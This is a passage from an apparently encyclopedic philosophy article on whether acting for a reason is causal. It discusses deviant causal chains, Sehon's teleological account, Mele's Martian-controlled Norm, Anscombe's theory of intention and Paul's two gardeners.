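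4. Every attempt to say this has let in deviant cases, excluded ordinary actions or brought in goal-direction under another name, such as "guidance" or a "normal" process.
5. So there is probably no such condition.
6. So explaining behaviour by its goal is probably not a kind of causal explanation.
7. We often do explain behaviour correctly by its goal.
8. So there are probably correct explanations of behaviour that are teleological and do not reduce to causal ones.

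The step from 4 to 5 is only as strong as the record of failures, and the sensitivity condition has done better than that record suggests. Löhrer gives a more general reason to expect failure, arguing that "in the right way" is a normative expression and so has no place in a science of causes, since causal relations either hold or don't. But the phrase is a placeholder, and what replaces it need not be normative, as the account of sunburn showed.

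A follower of Davidson will reject premise 1. Davidson accepted that nobody could state the condition and still held that explanation by reasons is causal. Even if nobody can reduce such explanation, Sehon needs a further argument to show that it isn't causal.

Sehon also argues, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that if causal accounts were correct, common-sense psychology would be committed to claims about the nature of the mind that it does not make. In the 2008 paper he writes that when we make sense of someone we are not even assuming that her mental states match up neatly with the kind of physical states that could cause her movements. A father who says that Josephine went up for her shoes has no opinion about her brain. Someone who says that a pill cured his headache may likewise have no opinion about chemistry, but he has still made a causal claim, which he would have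 to withdraw if nothing in the pill had any effect on him. The two sides disagree about whether the father would also have to withdraw his explanation if nothing in Josephine's mind had any effect on her legs.

Sehon holds that goals do not reduce to anything physical, but he accepts that mental facts cannot change unless some physical fact changes too. Many philosophers have wanted to explain this dependence by laws that link each mental property to physical ones, but nobody has found such laws. Sehon thinks it is explanation enough that we are made of physical particles. Walden, who doubts much of Sehon's book, finds this convincing. He adds that a law linking mental and physical properties would only state that they go together, which is what we wanted explained.

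### Sehon's answer to Davidson's challenge

Larry could have gone to Gus's for a haircut or for a cream soda. On Sehon's account, different goals support different counterfactuals, even when the behaviour is the same. If Larry went for the haircut, he would still have gone even if Gus had run out of soda, but he would have stayed at home if Gus had hurt his hand and stopped cutting hair. If he went for the soda, the reverse is true. We can find the reason on which he acted by asking what he would have done in such cases, without mentioning causes.

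Löhrer and Sehon also attacked the challenge itself in a joint 2016 paper, which Löhrer summarizes. They take Davidson to be making an inference to the best explanation. Something must make it true that Larry went for the haircut, a causal fact would do so, and nobody has offered anything better. The teleologist replies that the fact that Larry directed his trip at getting a haircut would also make it true. Without independent evidence, each side can point to a fact that the other does not accept as basic, so neither gains an argument against the other. If the challenge is a problem for one side, they say, it is equally a problem for the other.

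They add that Davidson's theory does not help us find out which reason Larry acted on. It implies that his trip had a physical cause covered by some strict law, but it does not settle whether that cause was the wish for a haircut or the wish for a soda. The causalist cannot read Larry's mind or watch the chain of events in his brain, so she has to rely, like the teleologist, on what he says and does, and on what he would have done in other circumstances.

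This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that causalism gives us a better way of *discovering* people's reasons. Davidson's question, though, was about what the difference between the two reasons consists in. Two doctors may use the same tests to decide which infection gave a patient his fever and still disagree about what an infection is. The claim of a stalemate is more important, but Walden complains that it is unfair. Sehon doubts that anyone can analyse what it is to direct behaviour at a goal, but points out that nobody has analysed causation either. Walden answers that we accept an unanalysed notion of causation because we cannot do without it, and that we have no such reason to accept a newly proposed notion. Sehon could fairly reply that "in order to" isn't new, since people used it long before anyone had a theory of action. But a causalist wants to keep the phrase too and explain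 it, and she has at least part of an explanation.

The test of value can pick out the wrong reason when someone acts on the worse of two reasons. Löhrer quotes a case of Mele's in which Al mows his lawn one morning. The time suits his schedule, and mowing then would also let him get back at his neighbour, who woke him at dawn with her own mower. Suppose that Al cares more about his schedule and thinks revenge rather petty, but that he mowed for revenge. If we choose the most valuable goal the mowing could serve, we will get his reason wrong. We get it right if we use the counterfactuals, because he would have stayed in bed had the neighbour been away. So where value and counterfactuals disagree, we have to follow the counterfactuals, and the test of value can only exclude goals, such as becoming Pope, that make no sense for the agent to pursue. The 2016 version of the criteria avoids the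 mistake because it requires only that the goal be of *some* value to the agent.

### A causal explanation under another name?

If Sehon's explanations depend mostly on counterfactuals, we may wonder whether they are causal after all. He anticipated this. In *Teleological Realism*, as Walden reports, he held that a teleological explanation has two counterfactuals at its core. In the case of Telemachus, the first is that he would not have gone to Sparta if he had not had the goal of finding his father, and the second is that he would have gone to Troy if finding his father had required it. A causal explanation has something like the first, with "desire" in place of "goal", but Sehon says it has nothing like the second.

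Walden doubts that the claim about Troy is part of what we mean. Sehon explains it as saying, roughly, that the agent would have done whatever it took. Walden objects that we wanted to know why Telemachus went to *Sparta*, and that being told he would have gone anywhere is no help. But it is some help, because it rules out the feast as his reason. A man who wanted a good dinner would not have followed his father's trail to Troy. Walden is right that "whatever it took" is too strong, since Telemachus would presumably not have burned down the palace to get news of his father. We still learn that, within limits set by the other things he cared about, his route depended on where he thought he could find his father.

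A causalist can welcome that dependence because, as Capraru points out, causation is a kind of dependence according to several theories. On the interventionist theory, for example, a cause is something we could change to change the effect. In Capraru's example, Amelie has reasons to visit both Carol and Steve in Chicago, and goes to see Carol. If we could remove only her reason to see Carol, she would not visit her, so on the interventionist theory that reason is a cause of her visit. Sehon's counterfactuals about Telemachus describe even more dependence of this kind, because what Telemachus wants affects where he goes as well as whether he goes. Sehon can reply that causation is more than dependence, or that a fact about goals can make these counterfactuals true without involving a cause. Capraru thinks the first reply does not hurt causalists, since he argues that causalism also fits theories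 on which causes produce their effects. Whether the second reply works depends on what makes counterfactuals true.

### Joe and the radio

Philosophers call whatever makes a statement true its truth-maker. For the causalist, the truth-maker for "Larry went for a haircut" is a fact about what caused the trip. Walden suspects that for Sehon it may be only the fact that an ideal interpreter would attribute that goal to Larry, which would fit badly with the "realism" in Sehon's title. Sehon himself holds that facts about goals are truth-makers in their own right and need not consist in anything else. Stoutland (2007) quotes him as also leaving it "a brute, irreducible fact" that the principles of common-sense psychology hold reliably of human beings.

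Sehon agrees that there are no bare counterfactuals, meaning counterfactuals that are true without anything in the actual world making them true. If a glass would have broken had someone dropped it, that is because of what the glass is actually like. Likewise, something must make it true that Josephine would have gone to the kitchen had she thought her shoes were there. Sehon says, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that "the relevant counterfactuals are grounded in the teleological facts".

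The reviewer tests this on Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. We try to find out which by asking what he would have done if his wife had been out shopping. If he would still have turned it up, that seems to show that he was trying to scare the cat. But it is also compatible with his having done it to annoy his wife, since with her out he might have done it to scare the cat instead. The reviewer concludes that what Joe would have done depends on which reasons he had, and that the counterfactuals are therefore not grounded in the teleological facts.

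Joe's having a certain goal cannot simply consist in facts about whether he would still have acted in other circumstances, because the same facts of this sort can be true of two men with different goals. Suppose one man turns up the radio to annoy his wife and would otherwise have done it to scare the cat, while another does it to scare the cat and would otherwise have done it to annoy his wife. Each would still have turned it up if only his wife or only the cat had been out, but not if both had been.

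Sehon holds the reverse, that the goals ground the counterfactuals, and the reviewer's conclusion seems too quick as an objection to this view. What Joe would have done with his wife out depends both on the goal he actually had and on his wish to scare the cat, which he did not act on. Both are facts of the kind Sehon regards as basic, so he only has to admit that the goal of one action does not by itself settle what the agent would have done otherwise. Causation is similar. If one assassin shoots the victim while another stands ready as a backup, the victim would have died even if the first had not fired, and yet the first killed him. So "he would have died anyway" is poor evidence about who killed him, but counterfactuals about his death could still be based on facts about causes.

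Still, the admission weakens Sehon's answer to Davidson, since asking what the agent would have done was supposed to reveal which reason he acted on. When the agent also has a backup reason, we need to ask more detailed questions. Would Joe have turned the radio down again when his wife complained, or when the cat ran off? Usually the answers will settle the matter. If they did not, Sehon would have to say that one of the goals was Joe's and that nothing more can be said about what this amounts to. The causalist might be equally unable to find out which goal it was, but she can at least say that one desire moved his hand and the other did not. The climber example shows that this cannot be the whole difference between acting on a reason and merely having it, but in Joe's case it does describe the difference, which Sehon can only name.

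### Norm and the Martians

Mele argues that the teleologist's conditions, like the simple causal condition in the climber case, count too much behaviour as action. In a 2000 paper he argued that people who explain actions by their goals need causalism, and he used a case like the following against Wilson. Norm wants to fetch his hat from the roof and is about to climb a ladder. Martians read his intention, paralyse his body and apply electrical jolts to his muscles, so that his body climbs the ladder just as he intended. If they see any sign that he is about to change his mind, they give him back control.

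Norm's climbing meets all of Sehon's criteria. Climbing the ladder is a good way to get the hat, he wants the hat, and if the hat had been in the garage, he would have intended to go there and the Martians would have moved him there. So on Sehon's account, Norm is acting when he climbs the ladder. Mele thinks it is obvious that Norm is not acting, since the Martians are controlling his body.

The ladder case is a version of Peacocke's neurophysiologist case, and it also meets the sensitivity condition. A causalist who wants to exclude Norm can say that his intention does not cause the movements in the right way, but she must then explain what "in the right way" means. So the case is a problem for Sehon, but it is not yet evidence for causalism.

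Sehon accepts that Norm acts. He argues that if Norm had been about to squeeze a trigger and kill someone, we would hold him fully responsible, which is evidence that squeezing it was his action. The inference is natural for Sehon because he takes free actions, actions for which we are responsible, intentional actions and goal-directed actions to be the same. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that anyone who doubts that Norm squeezed the trigger will also doubt that he is responsible for its being squeezed. We could also blame Norm for intending to kill and for being about to, much as we blame someone whose attempted murder fails. That would explain why he seems guilty even if the Martians fired the gun.

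Sehon's other argument uses a case in which he thinks the agent clearly acts. Jane's right index finger is paralysed. Doctors implant a tiny device in it that can move it in all the ways she once could. A second device, in her brain, detects when she is about to move the finger and passes this on to a computer, which sends signals that move the finger as she planned. Sehon says we would not treat these movements differently from Jane's other actions, and Norm's situation seems relevantly similar.

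The reviewer replies with the case of Jaya, who has a neurological disorder that prevents all her intentions from reaching her muscles. A computer detects them and moves her body through implants. When Jaya intends to raise her hand, the reviewer says, roughly speaking the computer makes it rise. She acts in forming the intention, but we may reasonably deny that she raises her hand, and if so we should say the same about Jane's finger.

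This seems wrong. If Jaya pours herself a glass of water every morning, drinks it and washes the glass, it is very odd to say that she only forms intentions while a computer washes up. Healthy nerves also make hands rise in response to intentions, and we don't credit the nerves with the action. Jane's case does show that it makes no difference if the route from intention to movement runs through a machine. But the Martians, unlike a machine, have plans of their own. Each time, they choose to make Norm's body do what he intended, and they could choose otherwise. Jane's case therefore leaves open whether it matters that the route runs through someone else's choice. The same feature made the neurophysiologist so hard to classify. In 2019 Mele argued, against Sehon's defence, that his example is still a successful counterexample to Sehon's non-causal condition for acting in pursuit of a goal.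 He also answered Sehon's criticism of his work on deviant chains.

The reviewer had proposed another version, in which the Martians paralyse Norm and make his body climb the ladder before he has formed any desire or intention to climb it. Sehon grants that Norm is not acting in this case, and argues that his own account implies this. Norm would be amazed to find his body walking to the ladder and going up. His amazement would make no sense if he were climbing in order to fetch his hat. The most reasonable theory of Norm therefore does not attribute that goal to him, and so he does not have it. The same holds even if the Martians step in only moments before he would have decided to climb.

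The reviewer objects that our own actions can surprise us. In his example, he is deep in thought about Sehon's book and is amazed to find himself beside the kitchen stove, though someone who knows him well would see at once that he had followed the smell of freshly baked cookies. But he is surprised at having gone there without noticing. Once he notices, he can probably say what he came for, and he can turn round and leave, whereas Norm watches his legs climb and can only guess why.

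A third version is harder for Sehon. Norm now wants both to climb the ladder and to clean the garage. He has not decided to do either, but if left alone he would soon decide to climb. The Martians make him climb before he decides, and they will stop at once if he gives the right sign. The reviewer reasons that since Norm wants to climb, his behaviour fits his psychology, so Sehon, who said that Norm acts in the original case, should say the same here. It is then puzzling how adding a mere desire could turn a body moved by Martians into a man climbing a ladder. The puzzle gets worse if we know, for instance, that Norm is fond of the hat and hates to leave things lying about, because then we could already have made sense of the climb in the version without the desire.

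Sehon need not accept that Norm acts in this version. Norm is still undecided between the ladder and the garage, so he would be just as amazed to find himself halfway up the ladder, and Sehon can appeal to this again. But the goal suits the behaviour, Norm values it, and the Martians can make the counterfactuals true by following whatever he is about to decide. So if Norm isn't acting, it must be because he has to look at his legs to learn that they are climbing. Sehon treats this as one more fact that a good theory of Norm has to fit, whereas Anscombe holds that someone who knows of his movement only by observing it is not moving intentionally.

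## Judging by the question "Why?": Anscombe and her followers

When the Martians moved Norm before he had made up his mind, he could only learn that he was climbing by watching his legs. In *Intention*, G. E. M. Anscombe (1957) made how people know what they are doing central to the account of action. Anscombe, a pupil of Wittgenstein's, published the book six years before Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", so she was not replying to him. She held that intentional actions differ from other things people do in being the ones "to which a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application". In this sense of "Why?", a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social, since it begins with a question that one person can ask another.

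### When the question does not apply

Anscombe saw a danger of circularity, because "a reason for acting" is no easier to define than "an intentional action". So she explained which "Why?" she meant partly by looking at the three ways someone can reject the question.

1. *She did not know she was doing it.* A woman crossing a kitchen may not know that she is leaving footprints. If we ask why she is dirtying the floor, she can say that she didn't know she was. She is crossing the kitchen intentionally, but she isn't dirtying the floor intentionally.
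2. *She knew it only by observation.* Someone may learn from a mirror that she is frowning.
3. *She can name only a mental cause.* "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" explains what happened without giving a reason for doing it.

Anscombe uses "mental cause" for whatever a person would mention if asked what led up to her action, thought or feeling, such as a noise she heard or an idea that came into her mind. Daniel Lindquist, in the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Two different pictures of how we are related to the world*, points out that a mental cause in this sense need not be a mental event and can be, for example, a loud bang.

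Someone who answers "For no particular reason" has not rejected the question, so the test can count idle humming and doodling as intentional. Another natural way to reject the question is to say "It was involuntary". Anscombe agreed, but she wouldn't use the word "involuntary" to explain the test, since that would assume what she was trying to explain. Her restriction is close to Bishop's constraint, although she wasn't trying to analyze action in terms of causes.

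Anscombe still had to separate mental causes from reasons, and the two can look alike. "I killed him because he killed my brother" mentions a past event, just as "because I was startled" does. She answered that revenge involves the ideas of good and harm. The avenger thinks his victim wronged him and means to harm him in return, whereas a person who jumps at a bang needn't think anything good or bad about it. She admitted that the line is sometimes blurred, as when someone says "I put it down because he told me to".

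Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, gives a case in which the line is clear. Your friend comes to a crossroads, sees a sign pointing left, and turns left. A stranger who has never heard of signposts comes to the same crossroads, sees a plank with a tapered end, and also turns left. He can explain that looking at the plank made him decide to go that way. Both explanations mention the sign, but only your friend followed it. She may have done so without thinking about it, so the difference can't be some extra thought she had at the crossroads.

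### Asking the two climbers

Suppose someone asks the survivor on the mountain why he loosened his hold. If he lost his grip, he can reject the question by saying that he didn't loosen it and that his hand slipped. If we ask what made it slip, he will say that the thought of being rid of the other man unnerved him. That thought is a mental cause, an idea that came into his mind and led to the slipping. If he let go on purpose, he can answer that he did it to get rid of the weight.

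But both men might say "because I wanted to be rid of him". Anscombe noticed that people use "I wanted" for mental causes as well as for intentions, so the wording doesn't settle the matter. Her further test is that someone who does one thing in order that another should happen can't also accept that the second won't happen if he does the first. A climber who has noticed that the rope is tied to his own belt can't go on loosening his hold *in order to* be rid of the weight, though his nerves may still make his hand open. Unlike Sehon's test, which concerns how each man would have behaved, Anscombe's concerns what a man can consistently take himself to be doing.

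After the climber forms the intention to let go, he can tell us why he is going to do so. But when the intention unnerves him and his hand opens, he finds out that it is opening, and his explanation of this movement is that his nerves caused it.

A real survivor might lie. Anscombe asked whether people can settle what their intentions are just by saying what they are, and she had in mind a man who disowns a result that he knows he is producing. The test is about what someone could truthfully answer, so an onlooker still has to judge whether the answer is truthful, and will often rely on the kinds of evidence that Sehon describes.

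### The order of means and ends

Anscombe's main example is a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump. The pump fills a house's cistern with poisoned water, and so he poisons the inhabitants. Asked why he is moving his arm, he says that he is pumping. Asked why he is pumping, he says that he is filling the cistern, and asked why he is doing that, he says that he is poisoning the inhabitants. Anscombe labelled these four descriptions A to D and called the series the A–D order. She held that the man performs one action, that each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the one before it describes, and that the last gives his intention in doing all of it.

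Anscombe did not think that four thoughts have to pass through the agent's mind. She found it absurd to treat such reasoning, written out in full, as a record of what went on in someone's head. We write it out to show how the descriptions are ordered, and that order can be there even when someone acts quickly or from habit.

As in the story of the man who lets go on purpose, each event in the nervous climber's story causes the next. His hand opens, the rope runs out, the other man falls, and the weight is gone. But we can't get from one event to the next by asking "Why?", because the nervous climber didn't open his hand in order to let the rope run out. A causalist may reply that the man who lets go had a plan, and that the plan caused what he did. She must then explain how the plan had to cause it, and the problem of deviance arose from that question.

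*Deviant Formal Causation* (Paul, 2011) attributes a diagnosis of the causalist's mistake to Michael Thompson, a philosopher influenced by Anscombe. Thompson holds that in "she did A because she wanted to do B", the words "she wanted" need not name a further state that caused her to act. They can simply give a more distant goal. She is doing A, which prepares the way for B, but she hasn't started on B yet. On this reading, "he loosened his hold because he wanted to be rid of the weight" is true of the man who lets go and false of the one whose grip slips. It is true of both only if "wanted" names a state, since that state could also cause a tremor that loosens his hold.

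A former student of Anscombe's, in the discussion on Leiter Reports, recalls a remark of hers that supports this. Someone runs upstairs, stumbles at the top, and says "I thought there was another step". He is right to say so, even though no such thought may have occurred to him. Explanations that mention thoughts and wants therefore don't always report mental events. Still, Thompson's reading can't cover every use of "want". Larry may want a haircut for weeks and do nothing about it, so saying that he wants one doesn't give the goal of any action.

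### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe illustrates *practical knowledge*, a person's knowledge of what she is intentionally doing, with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If butter is on both lists but the man comes home with margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in his list. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list. When I write something other than what I think I am writing, Anscombe says, following an ancient author, "the mistake here is one of performance, not of judgment". Most knowledge is like the detective's list, since it comes from the things known, but practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she adapted from Thomas Aquinas.

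Kietzmann (2022) uses this to answer Davidson in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, arguing that the reason for which someone acts is the one that figures in her practical knowledge of what she is doing. Larry knows that he is going to Gus's for a haircut. He also has a reason to go for the cream soda, but that reason doesn't figure in his knowledge of what he is doing.

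The answer has trouble with people who deceive themselves. In Kietzmann's example, Adrian gives money to Betty, who is in financial difficulty, and thinks he is helping a friend, but his real motive is to appear generous. Kietzmann deals with this by adding a criterion from Georg Henrik von Wright, who held that the right explanation is the one that best fits a wider story about the agent's life and character, ideally one the agent would come to accept. This gives a sensible verdict about Adrian, but it means that his own view of what he is doing does not settle why he acts, and the additional evidence is much like the evidence Sehon uses.

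Davidson objected that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies may not be at all confident that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making them intentionally. Thompson answers that practical knowledge concerns actions in progress. "He is making ten copies" can be true while he is taking a break, or after a failed attempt, provided he can try again. That would leave a problem only when the agent gets a single attempt. Kietzmann thinks such cases are marginal, but they don't seem so rare. A footballer has only one try at a penalty, and he may score intentionally without having known that he was scoring.

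Anscombe's followers could make the weaker claim that the agent must know *some* description of his action without observation. The man with the carbon paper knows that he is pressing hard to make copies, and the footballer knows that he is shooting at the goal. This weaker claim still rules out the climber's case, because without observation he knows the slipping of his hand only as something that is happening to him.

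The original Norm, whose Martians faithfully carry out his intention to climb, is a less clear case. He can say without looking that he is climbing and that he is after his hat, so Anscombe's test seems to count him as acting. A follower of hers might object that the Martians' practical knowledge, rather than Norm's, is the cause of the climb. Anscombe discusses a man who directs a project without seeing it, and who knows what others are doing because they are carrying out his orders, but Norm has given no orders. So it's not obvious whose action the climb is, and people who judge by other tests are unsure too.

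### Intention as the form of an action

Anscombe held that when we call an action intentional, we don't mention any extra feature that it had at the time. An inner push accompanying the movement, for example, could not be what makes it intentional. The man at the pump also makes the handle squeak, and the same movement of his arm is intentional as pumping but not as making the handle squeak. The push would accompany the movement under either description. If we call it a push *towards pumping*, our explanation already includes the intention it was supposed to explain.

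She also argued that we shouldn't move the "real" intention back to something that starts the movement. As Jimmy Doyle describes her example on Leiter Reports, a man works a mechanism that keeps a distant object level, and he attends to the object, not to his arm. He means to keep the object level and knows that he is doing so. It would be strange to say that his intention was really directed at some earlier event in his body, which he may know nothing about.

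According to Anscombe, "intentional" relates to a form of description of events. Many descriptions, such as "paying the gas bill", apply only to people carrying out intentions, whereas "burning" can apply to a stove, which intends nothing. Some of her followers express this by saying that practical knowledge is the *formal cause* of an action. In Aristotle's terminology, a builder is the efficient cause of a house because he brings it about, while the formal cause is whatever makes the bricks a house rather than a heap. Paul uses "formal cause" for these followers' views, but notes that Anscombe never explicitly described her own theory that way.

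This gives Anscombe's followers an explanation of deviance. Paul describes a general method for inventing deviant chains: take an intention that causes an involuntary bodily response, and arrange the story so that the response happens to be what the person intended. The method works because the causal theory treats an action as a movement plus a mental cause, and specifies separately what the cause must be an intention to do, so one can always invent a case that connects these items in the wrong way. The followers say that adding further conditions won't help, because each condition still joins things that could have occurred separately. If an intentional action is a single thing whose form comes from the agent's thought, the nervous climber's case contains no such thing, only a wish, a tremor and a fall that no thought of his unites.

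The diagnosis explains why new cases keep appearing, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose that the climber decides to let go and thinks "Now I am letting go" just as his hand gives way from nerves. His thought is true, and he didn't need to observe his hand to have it. Yet it must not count as practical knowledge, or he would be acting. A follower of Anscombe can say that the opening of his hand only coincided with the thought and didn't carry it out. To explain what carrying it out involves, she can point out that his hand would have gone limp even if he had thought "Now I am letting out one metre", which is what the sensitivity condition would imply. Or she can treat "carrying out" as basic, as Wilson treats "directing". She has then told us what is missing from the climber's case, but not how to tell whether it is missing from a new one.

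### Anscombe on Davidson's "right" causal chain

In *Intention* Anscombe wrote that a motive, such as revenge, is "not a cause at all". But when she first tried to distinguish a reason for acting from other answers to "Why?", she said that the topic of causality was "in a state of too great confusion" to clarify the distinction. Browne argues that most recent writers have misread her as committed to strictly separating reasons from causes.

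Anscombe discussed Davidson's proposal in a later paper, "Practical Inference". As Browne quotes it, she accepts that having a reason is not enough, since it must also "operate as my reason". The agent has to be pursuing the end, and the belief has to be her ground for acting as she does. Anscombe objects that "not just any act caused by my having a belief" meets this requirement, and that the same goes for desires, as Davidson's own climber example shows. She says that Davidson and his defenders can only "postulate a 'right' causal chain", "in the happy security that none such can be found". Even if someone did find a causal connection, we could still ask whether the person acted "for the sake of the end and in view of the thing believed".

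Anscombe's joke about security was fair to Davidson, who claimed that there was a right way and that nobody could say what it was. It applies less well to causalists who have proposed definite conditions. Her other point is more interesting. If we can always ask the further question, then "he let go in order to be rid of the weight" does not *mean* that some causal condition held. But the condition may still pick out the right cases. Someone who has just learnt a metal's atomic number can still ask whether it is gold, if he doesn't know what gold is. When a causalist applies the sensitivity condition to ordinary versions of the climber case, the further question is easy to answer. It is harder to answer in the case of the neurophysiologist who reads intentions, and there Anscombe's remark has force.

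Kietzmann cites her other relevant paper, "The Causation of Action", as an argument against treating the explanation of action as causal, and as support for the view that asking "Why?" to learn a person's reasons begins a quite different inquiry from asking it to learn what happened in his nerves. John Schwenkler, writing on Leiter Reports, contrasts Anscombe with Davidson on whether each mental event is identical with some physical event. As he remembers the paper, her objection was connected with the idea that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

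There do seem to be two lines of inquiry, but they aren't wholly independent. If a neurologist showed that a spasm had opened the climber's hand, we would stop saying that he opened it in order to get rid of his companion. Anscombe's followers have to accept that some causal findings can refute an explanation by reasons, even if no causal finding can replace such an explanation.

Lindquist doubts that Anscombe's arguments in *Intention* apply to Davidson. She was arguing against people who want to divide an action into a movement and something mental that we can understand separately, and he says that Davidson never thought we could understand the mental part without understanding what the person is doing. This is a good defence of Davidson, who gave up the analysis, but causalists like Bishop, who want a reduction, can't use it.

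### Paul's two gardeners

Paul thinks Anscombe's followers avoid one kind of deviance but face another. They hold that an intention is a belief-like state which, when all goes well, is the agent's knowledge of what she is doing, and that this knowledge gives the action its form. Paul calls their claim about intention *Cognitivism*.

She imagines two gardeners, adapted from Anscombe's man at the pump, who move their arms in exactly the same way. Both have learned from a reliable source that the water contains poison, and both know that the people in the house, a gang of evil politicians, will drink it. When we ask Murderous Gardener why he is poisoning them, he says he wants to finish them off so that another party can take power. Indifferent Gardener says he doesn't care about that and just wants to earn his pay.

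Paul's argument runs as follows.

1. According to her targets, what a person does intentionally depends on what she knows, without observation, that she is doing.
2. Both gardeners know, without observing the result, that they are poisoning the people in the house.
3. So both are poisoning them intentionally.
4. But Indifferent Gardener only foresees the poisoning, which is a side effect of what he is aiming at.
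5. So the account gives his action the wrong form.

She calls this *deviant formal causation*. The poisoning fits what Indifferent Gardener knows he is doing, but only because he happens to know about this particular water. As with the climber, a condition meant to identify what someone did intentionally lets in something he did not do intentionally. But the climber doesn't act at all, while Indifferent Gardener is intentionally pumping, so his case threatens an account of *what* people do intentionally rather than of whether they act.

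Anscombe thought Henry Sidgwick's view that people intend everything they foresee was "obviously incorrect". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* describes a doctor who gives a dying patient a drug for terrible pain, knowing that it will shorten his life. The death may be neither the doctor's end nor a means to it, and this bears on whether the action is murder.

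Paul considers several ways of telling the gardeners apart without giving up the account.

- *What they say.* They give different answers to "Why?", but people often disown things that they fully intended. Something has to make the answers true.
- *How they think of the poisoning.* One thinks of it as an aim and the other as a by-product. But the account was supposed to explain what it is to treat something as an aim.
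- *How they reasoned.* Murderous Gardener reasoned from pumping to poisoning to a change of government, and Indifferent Gardener from pumping to a full cistern to his pay. Paul replies that both decided with the poison in view, so there is no neutral ground for leaving it out of one man's reasoning. Indifferent Gardener could even answer "Why are you poisoning them?" by saying that he has to fill the cistern to earn his pay, and this is the only water.
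- *What they want.* Desires can pick out too little. A bomber who kills civilians to terrify the enemy strictly needs them only to *appear* dead until the war ends, a point that Paul takes from Jonathan Bennett. Desires can also pick out too much. Indifferent Gardener might be a reluctant sadist who would enjoy the deaths but won't do anything to bring them about.

One could also follow Sidgwick and say that both men intend the poisoning. Paul has some sympathy with this, since people who go ahead have in a way accepted everything they expect to follow. But she thinks we need the distinction between intended and merely expected results to judge responsibility.

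### Why Paul thinks causalists do better

Paul's solution is to treat an intention as a commitment to bringing something about instead of as a kind of belief. Someone with such a commitment looks for means, avoids whatever would get in the way, and tries again if the first attempt fails. If the politicians switch to bottled water, Murderous Gardener will look for another way to poison them, and Indifferent Gardener won't. If the pump breaks, Indifferent Gardener will look for another way to fill the cistern. Paul says that everyone should accept that the two would behave in these ways. On her view their commitments explain why, because they cause the behaviour and keep it on course. She claims to have shown only that a causalist who thinks of intentions in this way is well placed to draw the distinction, not that a follower of Anscombe could never draw it.

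She adds that Anscombe's followers need to explain how practical thought gets an arm to move. If knowledge only gives the movement its form, its power to produce anything looks "occult". If they add an ordinary cause to move the arm, that cause is separate from the thought and can produce a movement without the thought that would make it intentional, as happened with the climber.

The gardeners are a reason to reject Cognitivism whether or not intentions cause actions in the ordinary way. Paul notes that David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, who hold that they do, face the same problem because they too take intentions to be a kind of belief. She does not claim to have solved the original problem of deviance, and concludes that "deviance plagues us all".

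### What a follower of Anscombe can answer

The best reply begins with a passage that Paul herself quotes, in which Anscombe says that if someone knows her actions will have a certain result, it is *possible* for her to intend that result in acting. So knowing about the poison makes it possible to intend the poisoning, but it isn't the same as intending it. Anscombe also says that the indifferent man's answer, that he was only doing his job, falls outside the range of answers that mark an action as intentional.

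The shopping list shows how the two men's knowledge differs. Suppose that the source was wrong and the water is clean. Both gardeners had a false belief about the water, but Murderous Gardener has also failed at what he was doing, like the shopper who comes home without the butter. Indifferent Gardener filled the cistern and earned his pay, so he hasn't failed at anything. His thought "I am poisoning them" was just a mistake, like an error in the detective's list. So his knowledge of the poisoning was never practical knowledge, even if he didn't get it by watching anyone drink. Premise 1 is true only if it is about practical knowledge, and then premise 2 is false of him.

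This avoids Paul's objection about reasoning, because it doesn't depend on what each man considered when he decided. It also deals with Indifferent Gardener's awkward answer. His pay gives him a reason to fill the cistern in spite of the poison, but the poisoning does nothing to earn that pay. On Eric Marcus's account, which Browne discusses, to act for a reason is to represent one thing as to be done because another thing is. Indifferent Gardener represents filling the cistern as to be done because earning his pay is, but he doesn't represent the poisoning as to be done.

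Paul would ask what makes it true that one man has failed and the other hasn't, if not their different commitments. A follower of Anscombe can say that this difference just is a difference in the structure of their practical thoughts, and that nothing more basic underlies it. Paul doesn't explain "commitment" much better, since she admits that it is no simple matter to say what it consists in. But Paul can explain why Murderous Gardener goes to tamper with the bottled water. If his practical thought leads him there, it affects what his body does, and a follower of Anscombe who denies that it is a separate cause still has to say how.

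## Deciding what the deviant cases refute

Paul concludes that every theory of action has trouble with deviance, but the trouble may be worse for some theories than for others. How bad it is for a causalist depends on which of three claims she makes about a person who acts for a reason.

1. *Causation.* The person's reasons, or her coming to have them, are among the causes of what she does.
2. *Causal explanation.* Anyone who explains her action by citing her reason is explaining it causally.
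3. *Reduction.* We can define what it is to act for a reason in terms of mental states and what they cause, without mentioning goals.

Bishop hoped to establish all three claims. Davidson kept causation and causal explanation but gave up reduction, except for the "ontological" kind that leaves the concept undefined. Barry thinks that only the claim about causal explanation makes someone a causalist. He points out that when Wilson and Sehon say causalism has failed, they mean that a reduction has failed. A causalist who never attempted one can agree with them. On Barry's view, she would have to attempt one only if she also held that all properties and explanations are physical or reduce to physical ones.

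### A death from arsenic

Suppose a man learns that there is arsenic in the soup he is about to eat, faints from fright, and breaks his neck. The arsenic caused his death, but he did not die of arsenic poisoning.

This refutes the definition of dying of poisoning as dying because of a poison. But it gives us no reason to doubt that arsenic causes the deaths of people fatally poisoned with it, or that "he died of arsenic poisoning" is a causal explanation. It also doesn't show that we can't define poisoning in causal terms, since a toxicologist can say what the arsenic has to do inside the body.

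The climber case refutes a definition in the same way, and the only premise required is the undisputed judgement that the climber didn't let go. It doesn't refute reduction, because the sensitivity condition excludes the case and is also causal. The record of failed definitions does count against reduction.

An anti-causalist who argues from the climber case that reasons aren't causes, or that citing them doesn't give a causal explanation, has to explain why reasons are unlike arsenic.

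### Are reasons causes?

An anti-causalist might argue that since each climber's wish caused his hand to open, causation can't be what makes one of them an agent, and so has nothing to do with acting for a reason. This assumes that whatever two cases have in common is irrelevant to both. But arsenic caused the frightened man's death and also kills people who swallow it, and it is clearly relevant to their deaths.

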